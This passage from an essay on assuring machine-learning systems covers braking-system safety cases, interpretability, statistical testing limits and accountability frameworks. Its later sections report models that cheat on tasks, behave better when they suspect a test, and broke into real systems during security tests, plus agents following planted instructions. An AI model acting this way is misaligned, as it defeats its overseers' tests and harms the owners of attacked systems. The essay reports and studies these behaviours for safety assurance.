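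| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs that don't exist on UK roads, and add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | That the choices made in development suit the requirements | Record why the team chose one candidate model over others that miss fewer signs but invent more |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets its targets on data its developers never used | Find out how much fog it can tolerate |
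| 6. Deployment | That it still meets the safety requirements in the real system, and goes on doing so | Repeat the tests after compressing the model to fit the car's computer, then monitor it in use |

The translation from the first stage to the second is easy to get wrong. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, so a camera that takes ten frames a second gives the detector nearly 60 chances to find the sign. Misses are rarely independent, because a branch that hides the sign in one frame usually hides it in the next. If they were independent, a detector that missed 5% of the time would miss ten frames in a row with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. A detector that finds 19 signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth can also reach 95%, so the requirement as worded would allow a car that drives through one stop sign in twenty.

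Completeness is also hard to achieve. The example divides conditions into four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage. That gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations for a single type of sign. Some are impossible, but the data are supposed to cover all the others.

AMLAS covers the learned component and not the whole car, so developers have to combine it with methods for the rest of the system, including ordinary software, which can also have bugs. In 2019, Bloomfield and colleagues found that the code of YOLO, a widely used object detector, lacked checks and could therefore load wrong but plausible weights. AMLAS is also designed mainly for supervised learning. Researchers have applied it to a reinforcement learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis, but Paterson and colleagues say that such systems need further work. The same limitation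 applies to a car whose braking policy comes from reinforcement learning.

### A complete case for an emergency brake

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. They identified two hazards. The system could miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which they call *ghost braking* and which the driver has no chance to counteract.

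The detector alone made too many false detections, so the team added a "safety cage", a second network that rejects images unlike the training data. Engineers who hadn't built the detector then tested both versions on separate images.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
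| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The cage solved the false detections, but it made the system miss about 18 times as many nearby pedestrians. Borg and colleagues conclude that the combined system met every requirement. However, their requirements allow two or more misses in only 1% of five-image sequences, while they apply a limit of 3% in their results. One of these figures may be a mistake, but the system fails under the stricter one.

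Their breakdown also shows a surprising imbalance between types of pedestrian. Across all distances, the cage caused 2,762 additional misses, of which 2,546 were men, 203 were children and 13 were women. The simulator has only a few pedestrian figures, so the cage may have classed one male figure as unusual. The overall rates don't show this imbalance.

In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, the system always started braking as soon as it should have, and it avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The system never braked in the 13 scenarios with other objects, but those objects were spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. The use of such simple shapes is an undercutting defeater for any claim about ghost braking on a real road, where the car will meet dogs, bins and shadows. Borg and colleagues list the limited value of synthetic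 "negative examples" among their main lessons. They also warn that nobody should ever use the system in a real vehicle.

They deserve great credit for publishing the whole case, including the software and the data, which lets outsiders find these things. Even this very limited system needed 34 separate documents, data sets and other items.

### Arguing that a system is interpretable enough

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a template for one part of a safety case. The template's main claim is that a model is "sufficiently interpretable in the intended context". Ward and Habli use "interpretable" broadly, both for models that people can follow directly and for those they can understand only with post hoc methods. Anyone using the template has to state which of these they mean, what has to be interpretable (a model, a component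 or a whole system) and in what context.

Three supporting claims follow:

- *Right method.* The method must provide the type of interpretability that the main claim promises, and it must be faithful enough to the model. A global summary of a car's policy won't do if investigators need to know why it braked on one occasion.
- *Right context.* The information must arrive at the right time, in the right setting and for the right audience. A car may need to explain itself only after an incident, whereas a diagnostic tool may need to do so with every diagnosis. It doesn't help a doctor if only the engineers can produce the explanation.
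- *Right format.* The audience must be able to understand the information and find it relevant.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Ward and Habli want developers to check whether explanations satisfy people, are faithful and contain the most relevant information. They also warn that an explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still mislead, as happened when low income seemed to explain the bank's postcode-based refusals.

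The template also requires developers to decide why they want interpretability. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, contrasts a project that must explain accidents for legal reasons with one where no accident is permissible, so predicting the model's behaviour comes first. Ward and Habli similarly distinguish looking back to find out what went wrong from looking ahead to prevent harm. Looking ahead is closer to assurance, and they favour global methods for it, which can support reasoning about a model's future behaviour in general.

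### A readable map between two networks

Ward and Habli's worked example is a system for diagnosing eye disease, which Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and DeepMind described in 2018. One network turns a three-dimensional scan of the retina into a map of tissue types. A second network uses the map to produce a diagnosis and a referral. According to *Advances in treatment and diagnosis of vision impairment*, the referral can be urgent, semi-urgent, routine or for observation only, and the system reportedly performed as well as clinical experts or better.

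In the template's terms, the main claim is that the logic of the whole system is transparent to retinal clinicians. The method is the two-step structure, which resembles how clinicians identify the tissue before making a diagnosis. The context is the clinic, where a map accompanies every diagnosis. The format is the map, which clinicians already know how to read. Nobody has interpreted either network, and the designers could presumably have achieved the same accuracy without the map.

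Ward and Habli call this method faithful by definition, because the interpretation of the system's logic is that logic. They are right about the connection between the networks. The second network receives only the map, so the scan can affect the diagnosis only through the map. A post hoc heat map comes with no such guarantee. But the connection between the networks doesn't establish the further claim that the system reasons like a clinician. The second network might base its diagnosis on a detail of the map that no clinician would consider, and the map wouldn't reveal this.

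### Whether the map supports a safety claim

A clinician who compares the map with the scan can catch mistakes by the first network. If the map is right and the diagnosis is wrong, the clinician has to notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit the map. So the map makes some errors easier to catch, but a safety claim depends on how many of them clinicians catch.

Suppose the system makes 50 wrong referrals in 1,000 scans, 30 because of a faulty map and 20 because the second network misread a good one. If clinicians catch 20 of the first group and 10 of the second, 20 wrong referrals remain. If a convincing map also leads them to overrule five correct referrals, the total is 25. We can't credit the map with any improvement without also knowing how the same clinicians do with the scan and the diagnosis alone, because the studies of reliance showed that people given more information don't always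 make better decisions.

Ward and Habli offer no such figures. They write that the map increases clinicians' understanding of the system and their trust in it, but more trust makes patients safer only if the system is trustworthy. Because they designed the template to fit inside a wider safety case, somebody else could supply the missing evidence. Without that evidence, the example supports the claims that clinicians *can* check part of the system's work and that an investigator with a stored map can tell which of the two networks went wrong.

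A readable map can also create a hazard. Paterson and colleagues report that a team using AMLAS for a prostate cancer system found a new problem during deployment, when the system classified a case correctly but marked too little of the tissue on its map. A pathologist relying on that map could underestimate the disease. The team had to reassess the hazards it had listed at the start.

### Transparency levels in IEEE 7001

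Ward and Habli's template requires the right information for the right audience, but leaves developers to decide how much each audience needs. IEEE 7001, an international standard, offers a scale for this. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) presented the standard as a draft, and IEEE, the engineering association that publishes it, has since ratified it (*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, 2023).

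The standard defines measurable, testable levels of transparency for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For users, the lower levels require documentation and training material. At higher levels, users must be able to ask the system why it just did something, or what it would do in a given situation. Certifiers need information about how developers designed and tested the system, and investigators need recordings of what it did. The required level can vary by group and product, so a delivery robot might need only a modest level for its users but a high one for investigators.

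*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that the standard defines transparency as a transfer of information "from an autonomous system or its designers" to a stakeholder. The paper distinguishes *machine transparency*, which covers what happens inside the system and why it gives a certain output, from *assurance transparency*, which covers the decisions people made while developing and using it. Certifiers need a great deal of assurance transparency because some information, such as why the SMIRK team added a safety cage, isn't in the network's weights.

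A manufacturer that meets a high level has shown that information is available, but not that the car is safe. A car that brakes hard for shadows is unsafe even if it explains this promptly and in plain language. The ability to answer "what would you do if…?" comes closest to assurance because each answer is a prediction, and engineers can check a sample of these predictions in a simulator.

### Safety cases for generative and agentic AI

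Developers now write safety cases for language models and for agents built on them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe three reasons why the traditional approach is not enough on its own:

- Developers discover what a model can do after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. A list of hazards made during design will be incomplete.
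- There is often no agreed right answer to test against. Developers may then argue that the model is no worse than the people or software it replaces.
- A company that builds a product on another company's model may not control updates to it. The model it tested last month may not be the one its customers use today.

The argument by comparison is practical, but it is only as strong as its baseline. Lee and colleagues point out that many baseline systems never received formal certification. The third problem is easier to address in principle. The company can tie its case to one version of the model and retest after every change, as AMLAS already requires when developers update a component. Lee and colleagues want to go further and link the claims in a case to live measurements, so that the case changes with the system.

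Many of these cases rest on *inability* claims, such as the claim that a model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. The obvious evidence is that testers tried to make the model do it and failed. An undercutting defeater is that someone with better prompts or tools might succeed. No number of failed attempts completely removes this doubt, so the case also needs an argument that the testers tried at least as hard as a real attacker would.

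### Recording, generating and gaming defeaters

Engineers often document defeaters poorly, which causes trouble when a system changes or when the people who understood a problem leave. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and designed a standard form for documenting defeaters. The form covers what a defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it arises, how the team is dealing with it, and any remaining risk.

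One of their cards concerns a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument was based on the assumption that more sensors meant more reliability. But when individual sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify their shared errors, and the system may switch between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. A note reading "unless the sensors fail" would not have captured this. Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters were about as vague as "unless it doesn't work".

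They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team lists many trivial defeaters, answers them all and leaves out the serious ones. A form can't prevent this, though it gives an auditor more to question. Gohar and colleagues have demonstrated the cards on two systems but have not yet studied how other people use them.

Language models can produce many defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 that AI wrote for two industrial cases: an adaptive cruise control system and the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. People had reviewed these defeaters by hand, and the paper adds an automated review. Automating the review could save a lot of work, but if the models that write, challenge and review a case tend to miss the same hazards, the case may pass every check and still omit one.

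There may also be nobody who understands the safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood the system, but that pressure to release quickly and documents written by AI have weakened that connection. They propose that whoever approves a system should also state personally, in a small assurance case, that they understand the decision, the system in its setting and the safety argument well enough. The evidence would be the approver's ability to explain these things, reason about them, predict the effects of changes, and challenge and revise the argument. The approver would also have to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

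Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. Working out what the decision-maker needed to understand led them to change the system and the safety argument as well as the paperwork. They also devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but haven't yet given them to anyone.

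## Whether assurance requires explanation

Barrett and colleagues want whoever approves an AI system to show that they understand it well enough. An approver could thoroughly know a system's test record, limits and backups and still be unable to explain why it gives any particular output. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether that knowledge is enough.

### Krishnan's substitution argument

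Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that people often want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, and that they should therefore start from that goal and compare all the ways of reaching it. For the braking car, the goal is safety, and testing, auditing or monitoring might serve it better than explaining how the network works.

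Auditing shows how the substitution could work. Suppose a bank refuses 12% of applicants from one ethnic group and 30% from another with similar finances. An auditor can find this disparity without knowing anything about the bank's model. The auditor could also resubmit applications with only the postcode changed and see which decisions change. But this second test produces a modest explanation, because it shows what the decision depends on. Krishnan's argument is therefore stronger against demands to explain a model's inner workings than against demands for explanation in general.

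Monitoring can also work without explanations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for further cases after Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. A first scan searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious, and it did not require knowing why the models had acted as they did. However, it could only find harm that had already happened. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident.

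According to Pedeferri's *Against Interpretability* (2021), a summary of Krishnan's paper, Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability. The argument leaves open the possibility that an explanation is sometimes the best or only way to reach a goal.

### Medicines and human experts

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. A clinical trial can show that a drug helps patients without showing how, and many people think the same standard should apply to AI. The comparison is good but limited. Unlike a tablet, a model can be changed overnight by its developer, and it can behave differently because it is being tested.

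Human experts are a closer comparison. We trust surgeons largely because of their track record. In *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on the security of AI agents, Dykstra (2026) accepts that nobody inspects a co-worker's neurons, but argues that institutions have spent centuries building safeguards around human experts that AI agents lack. Patients can question a surgeon, and a court or licensing body can punish one. People work slowly enough for others to review what they do. They are also harder for outsiders to manipulate than an agent, which may follow instructions planted in a document. And people often say when they don't know, whereas language models write with much the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds.

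These differences make a good track record weaker evidence for an agent than for a surgeon. But none of them is a lack of explanation, and liability rules, slower deployment and better protection against planted instructions might address most of them without making the network less opaque.

### How far testing can go

Suppose a car fails in a fraction *p* of merges, and engineers test it in *n* merges chosen at random. The probability that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it doesn't fail, the engineers can rule out, at 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The limit is where

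(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the engineers would need about 4,700 tests to support the claim of 1 in 1,000.

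The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 merges are 100 scenarios with 30 trivial variations each, and the car does the same thing in all 30, the engineers have only 100 independent results, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 3%.

It also assumes that deployment resembles the tests. Suppose that 2% of real merges happen in low sun and that none of the tests did. The tests put no limit on failures in low sun, so the overall failure rate could be as high as

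(0.98 × 0.1%) + (0.02 × 100%) ≈ 2.1%,

about 21 times the limit that the formula gives.

The second assumption, that tests resemble deployment, is hard to justify without some explanation of the system. No test resembles deployment in every respect, so engineers have to judge which differences matter. They worry about low sun and ignore the colour of the other driver's coat because they have a rough explanation of what the car's braking depends on. They could do without one by sampling at random from real journeys, since a large random sample will include low sun about as often as it occurs. But that exposes the public to an untested system, and the results apply only to present conditions. They won't cover another city unless someone can argue that the cities don't differ in any way that affects how the car drives.

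### Right for the wrong reasons

The model that associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia shows how a system can pass its tests and still be dangerous. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk, so tests on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the association. But if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost that care, and the model's predictions for them would no longer have been accurate.

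A trial of the model in actual use would also reveal the problem, but some patients might die during the trial. Anyone who could read the model could see the problem beforehand. So explanation is very valuable in such a case, even if it isn't strictly necessary.

Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a similar view of medical AI. He considers opacity a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the data developers tested it on, or to help clinicians and machines decide well together. He favours designing models to be interpretable from the start over explaining opaque ones or trusting them for their reliability alone. The asthma case supports this preference, because the researchers found the association in a model they had built to be interpretable.

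### What explanations add to a clinical safety case

Besides verification, engineers carry out *validation*, checking whether a system's stated requirements are right for its intended use. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, argue that explanations help mainly when nobody has been able to write the requirements down. Without written requirements, developers of medical AI often try to build systems that outperform doctors. But performance varies between doctors and from day to day, and doctors may disagree about the best treatment.

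Explanations are also evidence for a model as a whole if they show that it relies on valid clinical factors in ways that fit medical knowledge. Jia and colleagues applied this idea to a system that advises when to take patients off a ventilator, and used the results in a safety argument. They conclude that explanation methods are valuable for assurance but not sufficient.

Explanations provide limited assurance partly because many cover only individual predictions. Jia and colleagues list 14 post hoc methods and classify 12 as local, whereas a safety claim covers every patient the system will advise on. Developers can collect many local explanations, but these are still only a sample of cases, as tests are. Even supposedly interpretable models become hard to follow when they have many inputs, or inputs of very different kinds.

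Agreement with medical knowledge is also limited evidence. A network may rely on breathing rate and blood oxygen, as a doctor would, and still recommend taking patients off the ventilator too early. Another network may fail the check because it relies on something important that doctors haven't discovered yet. The check also works only if the explanation is faithful. McDermid and colleagues warn that explanations presented as more rigorous or complete than they are will contribute to unjustified trust. In a safety case, such an explanation could be worse than none, since reviewers might ask for fewer tests.

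### Models that suspect a test

Some language models now detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves better whenever it detects signs of a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

The rule of three shows how serious this can be. Suppose a model acts harmfully at a rate *m* when it doesn't suspect a test and never does so when it does. If it recognises a fraction *r* of the tests, only the remaining (1 − r)n tests are informative, so *n* tests without a harmful action give

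m ≤ 3 / [n(1 − r)].

With 3,000 tests, the limit is 0.1% if the model recognises none of them, 1% if it recognises 90%, and 10% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit, and running more of the same kind won't help.

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 still rates the risk from misalignment as low. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic found this model more aware of its situation than the company's other recent models. According to the post, Anthropic also acknowledges that awareness of being tested affects the company's confidence in the model's safety.

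The card also covers awareness of being tested that the model doesn't put into words. cheema writes that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of a test appears connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that the card gives almost no estimate of whether awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair because we can infer from the 43% that many tests are suspect, but not how to correct their results.

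*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gives one estimate of the effect for Claude Fable 5.2. This is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model faced a task designed to tempt it into cheating, with or without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

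| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The work took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. It covers one task, and the line is far more obvious than the clues in most tests. Still, Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a known scoring flaw, although it had cheated in only about 10% of runs across a set of purpose-built traps. A developer who looked only at the traps would have had too good an impression of the model.

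Models can also behave worse when they suspect they are being tested. In the cybersecurity incidents, developers had told the models they were in a simulation, and the models attacked real systems. In its published principles, Anthropic therefore asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and to act as if the consequences may be real. If a model did this reliably, recognising a test wouldn't change how it behaved.

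Developers need evidence that a model will behave as well in deployment as it does in tests, and they can't get it just by watching the model in more tests. They have to find out whether its behaviour depends on what it believes about being tested. One way is to change the belief and keep the task the same, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders. The answer would at least partly explain the model's good behaviour. Assuring a pill or a brake pad doesn't require this kind of explanation, so the comparison with medicines doesn't hold here.

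### Evidence from inside the model

Developers have begun to look for unspoken suspicion directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one tool for this, the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. One turns a snapshot of a model's internal activity into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which should be harder if the text leaves out something important.

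Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some tests, the texts indicated that the model thought it was being evaluated but hadn't said so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases with other methods, such as varying the prompt. In a separate benchmark, AI investigators with the tool were better than those without it at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. The other checks still matter because nothing in the tool's training directly rewards the texts for being true or easy to understand.

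In principle, such readings could help to estimate *r*, the share of tests that a model recognises. But if a tool misses some cases, the estimate of *r* will be too low, and so will the resulting upper limit on harmful behaviour.

Internal evidence has so far been one ingredient among many in decisions about risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also considers how people use the model, experience with earlier models, the monitoring of training, and whether the model is capable of keeping secrets or reasoning without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, gives four grounds for concluding that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed:

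| Ground | How unlikely it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Evidence from inside a model belongs mainly under the last of these, alongside tests of behaviour. None of the four is enough on its own to support "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how independent they are. They may share a weakness, because if Anthropic's assessments can't detect some kind of misalignment, its experience with earlier models could be falsely reassuring for the same reason. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

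Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the overall risk rating for catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", because behaviour in the cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain.

Outsiders have tended to accept the risk ratings more readily than the arguments for them. An internal team and METR each wrote a review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, and both agreed with its level of risk but doubted parts of its argument and evidence. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is low, but describes such ratings as ultimately "a function of vibes". That is harsh, but no published formula turns a figure such as the 43% into a level of risk. For now, internal evidence is more useful for showing that a test is unreliable than for establishing that a model is trustworthy.

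### A fully explained car that crashes

Someone might go further and hold that a good enough explanation is sufficient for assurance. To test this, suppose a car has no neural network and its emergency brake follows a single rule: at 50 km/h, brake as hard as possible once an obstacle is 13 metres away. On a dry road the car can decelerate at 8 m/s², so it stops in about 12 metres. On a wet road it manages only 4 m/s² and would need 24 metres. It hits the obstacle at

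√(13.9² − 2 × 4 × 13) ≈ 9.4 m/s,

or about 34 km/h.

Anyone can understand this rule, and it faithfully explains every emergency stop because the car follows it exactly. Engineers can even use it to predict the speed of the collision, but the only conclusion it justifies is that the car is unsafe in the rain.

Even a complete explanation of a good system would not be enough to assure it. Engineers could use the explanation to prove that the car stops in time on any road with a given amount of grip. But as Dykstra points out about formal proofs in general, a proof holds only within its model and assumptions. The engineers would still have to measure how often real roads have that much grip, and someone would have to decide how many collisions are acceptable.

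### Dykstra's accountable partial understanding

Dykstra assumes that nobody will fully understand modern AI systems, and asks how organisations can still use them responsibly. He proposes *accountable partial understanding*, which means stating the limits of what people understand, backing claims with evidence that others can inspect, and making someone responsible for what remains unknown. He sets six necessary conditions, which the table applies to an AI agent that writes a patch for a security flaw.

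| Condition | For the patch |
|---|---|
| Bounded scope and explicit assumptions | It covers one route by which malicious input can arrive, and assumes that an existing filter still works |
| Inspectable evidence | The reviewer can see the changed code and the results of tests that the agent didn't write |
| Assigned responsibility | A named person accepts the patch and its remaining risks |
| Visible residual unknowns | A register records that nobody has tested related routes |
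| Actionability | The operator has the information and authority to undo the patch |
| Temporal maintenance | An update to the filter triggers a new review |

Dykstra derives five design principles from these conditions. People should limit an agent's authority in advance, and the limits should be tighter when there is little evidence. The agent shouldn't control the evidence about its own work, because an agent that writes a patch, tests it and certifies the tests provides no independent evidence that the patch works. Organisations should track their assumptions and notice when they fail. They should also give each person the information their role requires. Finally, they should make sure that people can still intervene, and keep a register of unknowns so that those people can see what isn't understood.

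He also suggests two ways to measure whether this works. *Evidence linkage* is whether each claim can be traced to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. *Invalidation latency* is the time a system takes to detect that an earlier claim no longer holds. For example, an auditor might change the filter at noon and find that the system flags the patch at 12:40. If the agent makes 30 changes an hour that rely on the filter, it will have made 20 based on an outdated assumption by then.

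The proposal suits agents better than a traditional safety case does, because agents can alter the software, tests and records that a safety argument depends on. It is also more realistic than requiring one person to understand everything. But the framework is untested. Dykstra illustrates it with three hypothetical examples, and no study yet shows that organisations following it have fewer accidents.

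Accountability is also different from safety. A manufacturer could state that its emergency brake fails on wet roads, provide excellent evidence of this, name the manager who accepted the risk, and keep selling the car. None of the six conditions sets an acceptable failure rate, so regulators would have to set one.

The register can list only the unknowns that someone has thought of, as Dykstra acknowledges. He also recognises that competition and fear of liability give companies reasons to leave things out. Agents already produce work faster than people can review it, and the proposal adds assumptions, registers and evidence for people to review. If companies use AI to maintain these records, they need checks that are independent of that AI. Two models with the same prompts, tools and data would provide very little independence.

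Dykstra treats an explanation as only one kind of useful information, and gives it weight only when it leads to evidence that people can inspect. But the last of his six conditions, knowing which updates invalidate which claims, relies on explanation more than this suggests, because someone has to know what the system's behaviour depends on. Engineers can often trace this through the code of ordinary software. Retraining a neural network might change any of its behaviour, so unless someone can explain which behaviour stays the same, the safe course is to repeat all the tests.
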